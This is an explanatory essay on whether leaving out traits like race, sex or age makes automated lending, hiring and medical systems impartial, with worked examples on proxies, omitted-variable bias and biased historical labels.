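# Can an automated decision system be made impartial by leaving out personal traits?

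## What does it mean for a machine to be impartial about a trait?

Banks, employers, hospitals and government offices use software to help decide which people get a loan, an interview, a treatment or a benefit. They often withhold some facts about people from that software, race and sex above all, and many people assume that the software must then be impartial about those facts. As an argument, the assumption looks like this:

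1. A computer responds only to the information that people give it and to the goals that people set for it.
2. Nobody gave this computer the trait (an applicant's race, say, or age, or temperament), and nobody set it the goal of favouring people who have the trait or people who lack it.
3. So the computer is impartial about the trait.

FICO, whose credit scores 90% of the top US lenders use, says on its website that the scores "help remove bias from the lending process" because they leave out age, gender, race, zip code and income, among other things. In *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations*, Fishelson-Holstine (2004), then head of research and development at the company, which was called Fair Isaac at the time, argued that scoring is fairer than a loan officer's judgement because it leaves out gender, race, religion and marital status, any of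 which can sway an officer who may not notice. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) makes the more careful claim that scoring may reduce discrimination, but only "to the extent it removes subjectivity from credit decisions".

Both premises are often true, but people use "impartial" for at least three different standards. Withholding a trait guarantees only the weakest of them.

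### What an automated decision system is

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most of the country's federal departments, defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a program counts even if it only gives a score or summary to an official who makes the final decision. A program can count whether it uses simple fixed rules or the latest AI. A program that only enforces a clear legal limit, such as a minimum age of 18, does not count, because it doesn't take over anyone's judgment.

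*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three ways to build an automated decision system. People can write the rules themselves and have a programmer turn them into code. They can train a program to imitate past human decisions, such as by learning to grade essays from teachers' marks. Or they can train a program to predict an outcome, such as repayment, from patterns in past records, and base decisions on its predictions.

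Lenders have long used both hand-written rules and prediction. In the 1930s, the Chicago mail-order firm Spiegel and some banks began to award applicants points for their occupation, marital status, race, income and neighbourhood, as the sociologist Barbara Kiviat recounts in *Credit Scoring in the United States* (2019). Professionals got more points than labourers, and home owners more than renters. Anyone whose total passed a threshold got credit. The people who designed these scoring systems chose the items partly by their own sense of what showed good character.

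In 1941 a doctoral student, David Durand, used a different method. Durand took loan records from several dozen banks and finance companies, sorted the loans into good and bad, and used a statistical technique called discriminant analysis to find which facts about borrowers best separated the two groups. Fair Isaac sold its first scorecard based on this principle in 1958. In a typical scorecard project, according to Fishelson-Holstine, analysts may find hundreds of facts with some predictive value and keep 8 to 12 of them. The finished scorecard still looks like a table of points, but the points for each fact come from the statistical analysis.

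Suppose a lender has records on 1,000 past borrowers from a time when it lent to everybody who asked. The application form asked borrowers for their date of birth and whether they had been in their present job for two years or more. The lender deletes the dates of birth before giving the records to a computer, so that age can play no part. Researchers call leaving out a trait in this way "fairness through unawareness".

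A *feature* is a piece of information about a person that the system receives as input, such as the answer to the job question. The *label* is the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict, here whether the borrower repaid. The *objective* is the quantity the system is built to maximise, here profit. The lender earns $100 on each loan a borrower repays and loses $400 on each default.

| Borrowers | Number | Number who repaid | Share who repaid |
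|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or over, two years or more in job | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| 30 or over, less than two years in job | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Under 30, two years or more in job | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Under 30, less than two years in job | 80 | 72 | 90% |

Without the ages, the computer has only two groups to compare. Of the 620 borrowers with two years or more in their job, 558 repaid, which is 90%. Of the 380 with less, 252 repaid, or 66%. The lender gains $100 when a borrower repays and loses $400 when one doesn't, so it breaks even when 80% repay (0.8 × $100 = 0.2 × $400). Lending to the first group made $31,000, and lending to the second lost $26,000. The most profitable rule available is therefore to lend only to people with two years or more in their job.

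The lender's staff could have written that rule by hand, giving ten points for two years in the job and a loan to anyone with ten points, and the decisions would be identical. But then somebody would have decided that a steady job deserves points, and a rejected applicant could in principle ask that person why. In the learned version, people chose the feature, the label and the objective, and the weight on steady jobs followed by arithmetic. This should lower our confidence in the second premise as a safeguard, because the fact that nobody instructed a learned system to favour something is poor evidence about what it rewards.

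### Impartial towards whom, and in what respect?

Bernard Gert, in the encyclopedia entry *Impartiality* (2005), held that people cannot understand a claim of impartiality without knowing which group and which kind of action it concerns. By his definition, a decision-maker A is impartial towards a group of people G in a respect R exactly when A's actions in that respect do not depend on which members of G gain or lose by them.

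The same agent can therefore be impartial in one respect and partial in another. A teacher may grade the class impartially and still call on boys more often than girls. A baseball umpire who likes high-scoring games may call close pitches in the batters' favour and still be impartial between the teams. A lender can be impartial between the manager's friends and strangers but not between the old and the young. Calling a computer impartial is therefore incomplete without specifying between whom and in what respect.

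Taken literally, Gert's definition would count every computer as impartial, since no computer cares who benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) avoids this with a broader paraphrase, in which a choice is impartial when a given property of the people in question does not influence it. This is the version to use for machines, because it concerns what the decision depends on rather than how the decision-maker feels about people.

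Gert also rejected most philosophers' assumption that impartiality is the same as treating like cases alike. He argued that an umpire who widens and narrows the strike zone every three innings, without caring which team it hurts, is umpiring badly but is still impartial between the teams. Hooker notes in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* that he has criticised Gert elsewhere for leaving consistency out. This dispute matters less for automated systems than it may seem, because consistency isn't enough on either view. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if the coach did this with perfect consistency, the runners could rightly complain.

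Sneaker colour is the wrong trait to use because it has nothing to do with running. So impartiality must mean ignoring irrelevant differences between people rather than all of them, which a lender could do by drawing lots. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a parent who has promised an heirloom to one of two sons tosses a coin to decide which of them gets it. The toss is an impartial procedure, but most people would call it the wrong one because it ignores the promise. Similarly, being impartial between job candidates means choosing on merit, which is a difference between them.

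John Stuart Mill wrote that impartiality, as a duty of justice, means being moved only by the considerations that ought to count in the case at hand. The Stanford entry criticises this definition as circular, and it doesn't much help somebody who doesn't yet know what ought to count. For a lender, the purpose of lending supplies part of the answer, since the chance of repayment clearly bears on it, but not all of it. Durand's statistics in 1941 showed that women were better credit risks than men, so sex was relevant in the sense that it was predictive, yet the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred American lenders from considering it. A society can decide that a difference should not count even though it predicts something, and nobody can derive that decision from loan records.

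### Three standards under one word

When people say that a system is impartial about a trait, they may have any of these in mind:

- The input standard: the trait is not among the system's inputs.
- The influence standard: the trait makes no difference to the decision by any route, direct or indirect.
- The outcome standard: groups with and without the trait do not fare differently unless there is a good reason.

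Each has a counterpart in the technical literature. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists twenty measures and definitions of fairness, and three of the definitions fit well here. Below, *x* stands for a person's features, *a* for the trait and *f* for the rule that turns inputs into a yes or a no.

The input standard, known as fairness through unawareness, requires that the decision *f*(*x*) not take the trait *a* as an input. The lender in the example meets this standard, as anyone can confirm by reading the list of inputs.

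For the influence standard the nearest match is "counterfactual fairness". Take a particular person and ask how likely a yes is. Then suppose that the person's trait had been different, let everything that depends on the trait change along with it, and ask again. The two probabilities must be equal:

P(yes, given the person as they are) = P(yes, had *a* been different)

This standard is demanding because it lets other things change along with the trait. A 24-year-old has seldom had time to spend long in one job, a pattern Fishelson-Holstine also mentions when explaining how loan officers count one fact twice. In the example, 80 of the 100 younger borrowers had been in their job for less than two years, against a third of the older ones. If one of those 80 had been 44, she would quite likely have been in her job for longer, and would have got the loan. Her age affected the decision through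 the job question, although no computer ever received it. Researchers call a feature that carries information about an omitted trait a *proxy*.

The outcome standard concerns a rule's results. Under the lender's rule, 600 of the 900 older borrowers (67%) and 20 of the 100 younger ones (20%) would get a loan. That gap alone does not breach the standard, because the lender would have a reason for it if the younger borrowers had defaulted far more often. But they repaid more often, 90% of them against 80% of the older group. Among those who repaid, the rule would have accepted 540 of 720 older borrowers (75%) and 18 of 90 younger ones (20%). The lender can't justify the gap by profit either, because the 80 younger borrowers the rule would reject had earned it $4,000. A short time in the job was associated with missed payments among the older borrowers, but only with being young among the younger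 ones. The computer had no feature that could distinguish these cases.

So the lender passes the input standard and fails the other two.

"Good reason" carries a lot of weight in the outcome standard, and this is where people who agree on all the numbers can still disagree. One formal version, "conditional statistical parity", compares groups only among people who are alike on factors that somebody has marked as "legitimate":

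P(yes, given the legitimate factors and *a*) is the same for every value of *a*

If the lender counts time in the job as a legitimate factor, the calculation shows no unfairness, because the rule accepts everyone with two years in the job, young or old, and refuses everyone else. If the legitimate factor is whether the person repays, the same decisions about the same 1,000 people show a gap of 75% against 20%. The formula doesn't determine which factors are legitimate, so somebody has to decide.

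A system can also meet the influence standard and fail the outcome standard, or the reverse. Suppose a lender refuses everyone in a certain town, and for historical reasons most people there share a religion. A resident who converted to another religion would still get no loan, so her religion has no influence on the result. But people of the town's main religion do much worse than others, and there is no good reason for this unless the town's borrowers really are bad risks. Conversely, age influences who passes an eyesight test for airline pilots, because eyesight declines with age, but hardly anybody would call the test unfair to older applicants for that reason. American law draws a similar distinction, with separate doctrines for treating people differently because of a protected trait (disparate treatment) and for unequal results without enough justification (disparate impact).

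If "impartial" means meeting the input standard, the opening argument's conclusion is true, but it adds little to the second premise, which already said that the trait was not an input. To show that a system meets the influence standard, the argument needs a further premise, that nothing else in the inputs depends on the trait. To show that it meets the outcome standard, the argument needs another premise, that any remaining gaps between groups have a good reason behind them. Whether these premises hold depends on the particular data and goals, so they may be true of one system and false of another, and pointing out that the decision-maker is a computer does not establish them.

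### From character to credit score

The history of lending gives some support to the idea that a machine is impartial. In 1841 the Mercantile Agency, an early American credit-reporting firm, began collecting opinions from correspondents around the country on the "character and assets" of business borrowers. According to myFICO, FICO's consumer website, the firm's subscribers came to want something simpler because the reports were subjective and many showed the writers' racial, class and gender biases. Later in the century, agents of the first consumer credit bureaus asked around about people's drinking and gambling. Department stores employed credit managers who interviewed applicants and noted how they dressed and carried themselves.

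These managers resisted statistical scoring. When Fair Isaac offered its scorecards to 50 banks and finance companies in the late 1950s, only one replied. Kiviat attributes this partly to the managers' belief that sound lending depended on assessing character, and partly to the work of digitising paper records. Computers led lenders to adopt scoring over the following decades, partly by accident. Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022) recounts that memory was scarce, so credit bureaus kept facts like the number of credit cards a person held and dropped impressions such as how responsible the borrower seemed. When the Federal Reserve applied the 1974 Act, it separated "statistically sound" methods from all others, and lenders found that a score was a good defence against an accusation of prejudice. In *A Written Statement of Fair Isaac Corporation on Consumer Understanding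 and Awareness*, St. John (2003) told a US Senate committee that scoring weighs the information in a credit report "scientifically, and therefore fairly", and that credit no longer depended simply on "who you know".

A program has no friends to favour, holds no grudges and does not get tired, whereas a loan officer may have all of these problems and also dislike an applicant's accent. Barocas and colleagues point out that written procedures in large organisations arose partly to limit such problems. A scoring program can limit them more thoroughly than any office manual. In a 2017 exchange in Cato Unbound, Caleb Watney called algorithms morally neutral and recommended them where they promise more impartial justice. Cathy O'Neil, whose essay opened the exchange, objected that people market them as "unbiased, objective tools" when they are not. Watney is right that a program has no motives,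 but O'Neil's objection holds for the criteria it applies.

A decision-maker without motives can still apply partial criteria. Hooker describes applying a rule impartially as being guided solely by the distinctions the rule makes. By that description, a computer is about as impartial as anything could be. But Hooker adds that a person might campaign for rules because they favour his own group, and then apply them to everyone with complete impartiality. The partiality is in the choice of rules, and applying them carefully does not remove it.

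Into the early 1970s, lenders routinely used race in their points tables. Kiviat cites one that gave an applicant 7 points for being white, 4 for being Hispanic and 0 for being black. A clerk with no feelings about race would have reached the same totals from this table as a bigot, and so would a computer. The 1974 Act took race out of the table, but lenders could still award points by postal code.

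## Can a system work out a trait that it was never given?

A postal code can stand in for race because many cities are segregated. Where one ethnic group makes up most of a neighbourhood, an address is good evidence of ethnicity, and a program can learn the pattern without anybody intending it. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, call a single feature like this a simple proxy. A complex proxy is a set of features that reveals the trait only in combination. Their example is a boys' school that began to admit girls in a particular year. Neither attendance nor age alone reveals a person's sex, but every former pupil above a certain age is a man.

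A reviewer can easily spot a proxy such as a postal code in a list of inputs, but a proxy formed by several features together is harder to notice because each feature may look harmless on its own.

### How weak cues add up

Often many features each carry a little information about the same trait, which researchers call *redundant encoding*. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) say this is why simply removing a protected trait from the inputs is ineffective.

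It doesn't take many cues. Suppose that a group makes up 20% of applicants, and that three cues are each three times as common inside the group as outside it. They might be a hobby, a type of school and a turn of phrase in the cover letter. Before anyone looks at the cues, the odds that an applicant belongs to the group are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If the cues are independent of each other, both inside the group and outside it, each one that an applicant shows multiplies the odds by three:

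- After one cue the odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.
- After two cues they are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, or 69%.
- After three cues they are 0.25 × 27 = 6.75, or 87%.

To see how many people this affects, suppose that 60% of the group and 20% of everybody else show each cue. Among 10,000 applicants, the numbers would be:

| Cues shown | Members of the group | Everybody else | Share who are members |
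|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 4,096 | 3% |
| Exactly one | 576 | 3,072 | 16% |
| Exactly two | 864 | 768 | 53% |
| All three | 432 | 64 | 87% |

(The shares for one and two cues are lower here than in the list because the absence of a cue is evidence too.)

Researchers usually use the AUC ("area under the curve") to summarise how well a set of features reveals a trait. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the trait gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. In the example, one cue alone gives an AUC of 0.70, all three give 0.84, and ten such cues would give 0.97.

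Real features overlap, so the AUC climbs more slowly in practice. An applicant's surname and place of birth, for instance, give some of the same information. But real systems may also have many features. The credit-scoring analysts in the previous section kept only 8 to 12 facts out of hundreds, while a modern learning system can keep them all. To measure their combined effect, Ceccon and colleagues train a second program to predict the trait from all the other features, and record its AUC.

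### What training does with a missing trait

A high AUC means that the remaining data contain information about the trait. A program that predicts job performance or repayment would come to depend on that information because training puts weight on whatever helps to predict the label. If the missing trait would have helped, its proxies help instead.

A small linear model shows this exactly. Suppose that an employer wants to predict the ratings that managers give to staff, and that past ratings *y* follow the rule

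*y* = *ax* + *bz*

where *x* is a person's years of experience and *z* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. (Constants and random variation don't affect the argument.) Let *a* = 1 and *b* = −2, so that managers gave one point for each year of experience and gave women two points less than men with the same experience. Women in the records also tend to have less experience. The slope of *z* on *x*, written δ, is −0.2, which means that with each extra year of experience the share of women falls by 20 percentage points.

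Now the employer deletes *z* to make the system impartial about sex. We can split *z* into the part that experience predicts and a remainder *r* that is uncorrelated with experience:

*z* = δ*x* + *r*

Putting this into the rule gives

*y* = *ax* + *b*(δ*x* + *r*) = (*a* + *b*δ)*x* + *br*

Because *r* is uncorrelated with *x*, the weight on experience that best fits the records is *a* + *b*δ = 1 + (−2)(−0.2) = 1.4. Statisticians call the extra 0.4 omitted-variable bias. It comes from the two points that managers took off women's ratings, not from any effect of experience itself.

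The penalty now applies to everyone with little experience, including men. A man with one year of experience now scores 4.2 points less than a man with four years, instead of 3 points less. A woman and a man with four years each get the same score. So leaving out the trait has moved part of the penalty from women to people who resemble the typical woman in the records, many of whom are women.

The same algebra holds with more features. The best linear model without the trait is the best linear model with it, but with *z* replaced by the best linear guess at *z* from the other features. Deleting the trait therefore changes nothing if that guess is perfect, and removes the trait's influence completely if the other features carry no information about it. If *b* is zero, so that the trait doesn't help to predict the label once the other features are known, no proxy gains any weight, however well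 the features reveal the trait. More flexible learning systems do not follow this formula exactly, but they also minimise their errors on the label, so training tends to push them in the same direction.

The value of *b* could reflect a real difference between groups or the prejudice of whoever made the records, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

### Race in medical images

In hiring and lending, a sceptic can usually guess which inputs are proxies for a personal trait, but medical images are a more surprising case. Radiologists have long believed, mostly without discussing it, that it is almost impossible to tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and that reading X-rays is therefore race-neutral.

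In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three collections of chest X-rays, covering about 209,000 patients in total. The networks reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from the other two. The team also got AUCs of 0.81 from mammograms and up to 0.96 from chest CT scans.

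The researchers then looked for the cue that revealed race and couldn't find one. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. When the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays to remove differences in bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. In most cases a ninth of the image worked nearly as well as the whole, and images of 4 by 4 pixels still gave better results than chance. The networks also did well on images filtered to leave only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. A developer who wanted to withhold race from such a system would have no particular feature to delete.

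Researchers still disagree about where the information comes from. Gichoya and colleagues found that prediction still worked within a single hospital and on a single type of machine, which counts against the idea that hospitals simply image different groups differently. But when they trained a network on images with an equal distribution of disease, the AUC fell to 0.75, so disease may matter more than their test with recorded diagnoses suggested.

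*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) describes a similar attempt with ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but they predicted race less accurately, and those results didn't carry over. The paper concludes that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations. *RadDiff* (2026) describes a network trained on 5,000 chest X-rays each from white, Asian and Black patients, and similarly attributes the network's success at predicting race largely to non-biological factors. These can include how staff take the image. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), the patient's position relative to the camera contributes a great deal.

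A hospital should care whether the information about race in its X-rays comes from how staff take them or from the patients themselves, since it can standardise only the first. The answer matters less for impartiality, because in both cases the images carry information about race that nobody entered.

A stronger objection is that Gichoya and colleagues gave their networks each patient's race as the label, so they showed only that somebody who looks for race can find it. A diagnostic system has no such label. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) answers part of this objection. The researchers took networks trained only to detect diseases, froze everything except the last step and retrained that step to predict traits. The features the networks had developed for finding disease also contained significant information about age, race and sex.

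Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, examined three foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other people adapt to particular tasks. One of them, DINOv2, had learned from ordinary photographs, yet a simple linear classifier could use its internal features for chest X-rays to predict sex with an AUC of 0.98, age group with 0.85 and race with 0.76. The figure for race is well below what Gichoya and colleagues got with networks built for the purpose, so how well a trait can be predicted from the data depends partly on the method used. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), three radiologists with over ten years' experience judged sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays, and a foundation model encoded more of this information than the radiologists could detect.

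### Personality from a photograph

An employer could ask about age, sex and race and record the answers. Temperament is vaguer, and an employer might think that a system can't be partial about a trait nobody has measured.

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), the economists Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan, Marina Niessner and Kelly Shue used software to estimate the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) of 96,000 MBA graduates from their LinkedIn photographs. The estimates predicted the graduates' business school rank, pay, seniority and job changes. They were only modestly correlated with grades and test scores, yet they improved predictions of career outcomes about as much as grades and scores did.

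Estimates of personality from photographs are crude for any one person. The method comes from a 2020 study by Kachur and colleagues, who trained neural networks on the photographs and personality questionnaires of about 12,000 volunteers. The correlation between the networks' estimates and the questionnaire results averaged about 0.24. At that level, the software ranks two randomly chosen people correctly on a trait 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

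It is also unclear what the software detects. A profile photograph shows grooming, lighting, clothing and a chosen expression as well as a face, and any of these might correlate with personality. The link to pay is also hard to interpret, because employers react to faces too. If managers promote people who look confident, software that scores confident-looking faces highly will predict promotion even if those people are no more confident than their colleagues. The scores might also partly reflect age or ethnicity, which are visible in most photographs.

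Like the linear model above, a system trained on photographs and past promotions tends to put weight on anything in the face that predicts promotion, whether or not we call it temperament. Even a weak signal can decide a close case, and a large employer has thousands of close cases. Guenzel and his co-authors warn that screening people this way raises concerns about statistical discrimination and personal autonomy.

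### Having the information and relying on it

A system may contain information about a trait without relying on it. Weerts and colleagues distinguish *proxy capacity*, the extent to which somebody could recreate the trait from a feature, from *proxy use*, the extent to which the feature affects the decision. For example, almost any collection of face photographs reveals skin colour, but a program built on the collection doesn't necessarily use skin colour to anybody's disadvantage.

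*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between being able to infer a trait and using a proxy for it. In its example, a bank knows which of four zip codes each applicant lives in, two of them mostly white and two mostly black. If the bank lends only in the mostly white areas, it is using zip code as a proxy for race. If it lends in one mostly white area and one mostly black area, perhaps because those two are suburbs, it could have inferred race but didn't.

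In a nastier version, the bank also knows how keen each person is to take a loan. It makes offers to keen people in the white areas, but in the black areas it makes offers only to people who are not keen and will probably turn them down. If half the people in each area are keen, then half the people in each area get an offer, and an auditor who compares approval rates will find no gap, even though the bank has refused every keen applicant in the black areas.

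Datta and colleagues therefore look inside the program. They define a program as using a proxy if some intermediate step in its calculation is strongly associated with the trait and has a causal effect on the output. They can check this for a program whose steps they can read, but it is much harder to check for a neural network that turns an image into hundreds of unnamed numbers. As recently as 2023, Glocker, Jones and colleagues wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it "remains unclear how we can establish whether such information is actually used".

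*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) describes one way to test whether a model relies on a trait it encodes. Researchers made a model encode the trait more or less strongly and checked whether its fairness changed too. If fairness changes with the encoding, the model is probably relying on the trait.

Other researchers erase the trait from a model's features and see how the diagnoses change. Askari and Golnari did this for age, sex and race together. They measured how often a system misclassified sick patients as healthy, and compared each age group with the largest one. With one foundation model, the error rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 percentage points higher than for the largest group before erasure and 5.4 points higher after. With another model, the gap fell from 13.6 points to 10.1. This is decent evidence that the systems had been relying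 on information about age. The evidence for race is weaker. The gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 points to 4.4 with the first model, but the uncertainty range included zero, and the gap hardly changed with the second.

However, erasing a trait can mislead researchers. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc at the back of the eye. If a glaucoma detector gets worse when researchers erase age from its features, it may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased. But the researchers may also have erased some real signs of glaucoma that look like signs of age.

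Ritvij Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, separates these explanations by pairing each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that age and sex no longer help to predict the disease within the pairs. If erasing age and sex still makes the diagnoses worse, they must overlap with real signs of disease. If it no longer does, the system had been using them as a shortcut. Sharma applied the test to six foundation models on eye photographs and chest X-rays. Before matching, erasing age and sex made the diagnoses worse in all 12 combinations of model and disease. After matching, no remaining loss was larger than the test could reliably detect. The smallest dataset, which had too few patients to match on sex as well as age, showed the harm to individuals. The ten healthy eyes with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to people 15 years older, on average,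 than the ten with the lowest, although their optic discs looked similar on the usual measure.

The amount of information about age that a model encoded did not predict how much it relied on age. On that dataset, the model that encoded the least about age lost the most accuracy when Sharma erased age and sex. This fits the algebra of the missing trait, in which omitting a trait has no effect unless the trait helps to predict the label. Age did help here, because the healthy patients were younger than the sick ones.

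For one of two models, the matched test wrongly reported an overlap in three of the six trials where Sharma had planted a pure age shortcut in artificial data. The test also covered only age and sex. For race, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports that chest X-ray models for single diseases encode race about as much as a baseline model trained only on everyday pictures, and suggests that the disease models therefore use race as a shortcut to a minor degree, if at all.

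Gichoya and colleagues went further than their evidence when they claimed that medical systems "appear to make use of" the ability to detect race. They inferred this from their own finding that networks can detect race and from earlier findings that diagnostic systems make more errors for some racial groups. But such errors can have other causes. There is better evidence that systems rely on hidden information about age and sex.

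### A test for single proxies

Lenders need a more routine check than a research project for each model. Many American lenders look for proxies among their inputs partly by judgement and partly by checking correlations. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Nirek Sharma, November 2026) proposes a more exact test. (This is not the Sharma who tested the eye models.) Nirek Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods, so it has a commercial interest in them.

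One way to test whether a feature reveals a trait is to look for the most revealing part of the feature, instead of measuring how revealing it is on average. In an old US census dataset that researchers often use, one feature records a person's relationship to the head of the household. Weerts and colleagues found that its association with sex was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two features are interchangeable. The figure was low because categories such as "not in family" contain both men and women, but nearly everybody in the category "husband" is a man. Nirek Sharma simulated a feature for which 91% of the people in one range of values belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population, even though the ordinary correlation between the feature and the group was 0.02.

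Sharma's test divides a feature into regions, such as the categories of a question or successive tenths of a numerical scale, and finds the share of group members in each. It flags the feature as a proxy if the share in any region is at least

*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π)

Here π is the group's base rate, meaning its share of the whole population, and *B* is the strength of evidence that the user demands. *B* measures how many times as common a region's values are among members of the group as among everybody else. The formula is the same calculation as the one with the three cues: start from the base rate, multiply the odds by *B* and turn the result back into a probability. With *B* = 19, the thresholds are:

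| Group's share of the population | Share of members in a region that triggers the flag |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 3% | 37% |

The threshold is lower for smaller groups so that the test is equally strict for all groups. If a lender used a fixed threshold of 95%, a feature would be flagged for a group that makes up 50% of the population only if its values were 19 times as common inside the group as outside it. For a group that makes up 3%, they would have to be about 614 times as common, so hardly any feature would count as a proxy for a small minority.

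Lenders seldom know their applicants' race, so they usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. This makes the results less precise, and Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. The correction fails for features used in the estimate, including zip code.

A more basic weakness is that somebody must choose *B*. Sharma suggests using as reference points the *B* values of features, such as credit scores, that differ between groups but that reviewers have already accepted. This is sensible if the earlier reviewers were right. But a lender could use this method to set *B* just high enough to allow the features it already has.

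The test is also applied to one feature at a time, as Sharma acknowledges. If a group makes up 20% of the population, each of the three cues at the start of this section raises the share of members to 43%. That is far below the threshold of 83%, so each cue would pass. Together they raise the share to 87%, above the threshold.

Passing the test doesn't show that a feature is harmless, even on its own, because the test only checks whether the feature reveals who belongs to a group, and a feature can harm a group without doing that. In the previous section, a lender's question about time in the job led it to refuse 80 young borrowers who had been good customers. People under 30 were 10% of all borrowers and 21% of those with less than two years in their job. With *B* = 19, the test would flag the question only if the second figure were at least 68%. Even with *B* = 3, a much stricter setting,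 the threshold would be 25% and the question would pass.

### Why not delete every proxy?

Lenders usually remove a feature once they identify it as a proxy. This can make their decisions worse, because most features help predict who will repay. If the lender in the example deleted the question about time in the job, it would have no way to tell borrowers apart. Since 81% of them repaid and the lender breaks even when 80% repay, it would lend to everybody. The gap between young and old would vanish, but the lender's profit would fall from $31,000 to $5,000, and it would lend to 128 more people who then defaulted.

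A system with many features loses less when it loses one. In data on Californians from 2018, Nirek Sharma found that a low level of education was a proxy for belonging to the census category "some other race", using the stricter setting of *B* = 3. Deleting education lowered the AUC of a program that predicts whether somebody earns over $50,000 from 0.896 to 0.887. That is a small loss, but it came from one feature and one group. A lender that checks every feature against every group that the law protects may have many more to delete. Education is also an obviously relevant thing to know when predicting somebody's income, whatever else it reveals. (Sharma proposes altering such features instead of deleting them.)

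Developers may also find it hard to know when to stop deleting cues. Suppose a system has ten of the cues from the start of this section, which together predict group membership with an AUC of 0.97. After the developers delete seven, the remaining three still give 0.84, and the last one alone gives 0.70. The AUC reaches 0.5 only when no cues are left. Datta and colleagues note that we should expect enough inputs together to predict any protected trait, and that banning such inputs would rule out most machine-learned models.

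Mathematical erasure, which keeps the features and removes only the information about the trait, has a similar problem. After Askari and Golnari erased race from the features of one chest X-ray model, the AUC of a simple linear classifier for race fell from 0.80 to 0.54, close to chance, but a small neural network still reached 0.67. For sex, the same kind of network reached 0.994 after the erasure, compared with 0.998 before. A developer who checked only with the linear classifier would have greatly overestimated how much of the information was gone.

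Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, argues that American law has no clear test for proxies and proposes comparing whole systems by their total proxy power. Under this approach, a lender choosing between two systems that predict repayment equally well should pick the one that doesn't use zip codes. This avoids judging each feature separately, and it gives a clear answer when the systems are equally accurate. But when the system with weaker proxies is also less accurate, somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could cap proxy power and adjust the caps as courts and developers learn more about what can be inferred from particular features.

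## Can past decisions and records carry the bias into the system?

Deleting a trait spreads a penalty around, as the example of the managers' ratings showed, but the penalty came from the managers. Zliobaite (2015), in *Data analysis discrimination*, explains how a fair and well-intentioned computing process can still discriminate. Most methods of learning from data assume that the historical records are correct and represent the population well, but often neither is true.

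Records may be incorrect because the label is a person's biased decision or measures something other than the event of interest. They may be unrepresentative because they contain few examples of a group or show outcomes only for people who were selected.

### When the label is a past decision

Suppose a college trains a program on its past admissions, with "was admitted" as the label. Groups A and B each have 500 qualified applicants. The college's selectors admitted 80% of the qualified applicants in A and 40% of those in B. The program receives each applicant's qualifications and type of school, but not their group. Attending one type of school has nothing to do with merit, but 90% of A and 10% of B attended it.

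| Qualified applicants | Number | Admitted by the selectors | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with that type of school | 450 | 360 | 80% |
| B, with that type of school | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| A, without it | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| B, without it | 450 | 180 | 40% |

Without group labels, the program can compare qualified applicants only by school type. It learns that the selectors admitted 380 of the 500 with the school type (76%) and 220 of the 500 without it (44%). If the college sets a cut-off at 50%, the program admits everyone with the school type and no one without it. It therefore admits 90% of A's qualified applicants and 10% of B's, a gap of 80 percentage points, compared with 40 under the selectors.

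The proxy alone would have narrowed the gap, because school type is an imperfect guide to the group. If the program admitted people by lottery at the rates it had learned, 73% of A and 47% of B would get in. The cut-off widens the gap. Selectors who admit 44% of one kind of applicant still admit many of them, but a program that rejects everyone with a learned rate below 50% admits none. If the college had included the group as an input, the same cut-off would have let in everyone from A and no one from B. Leaving the trait out therefore helped a little, but B's applicants would have done better with the prejudiced selectors.

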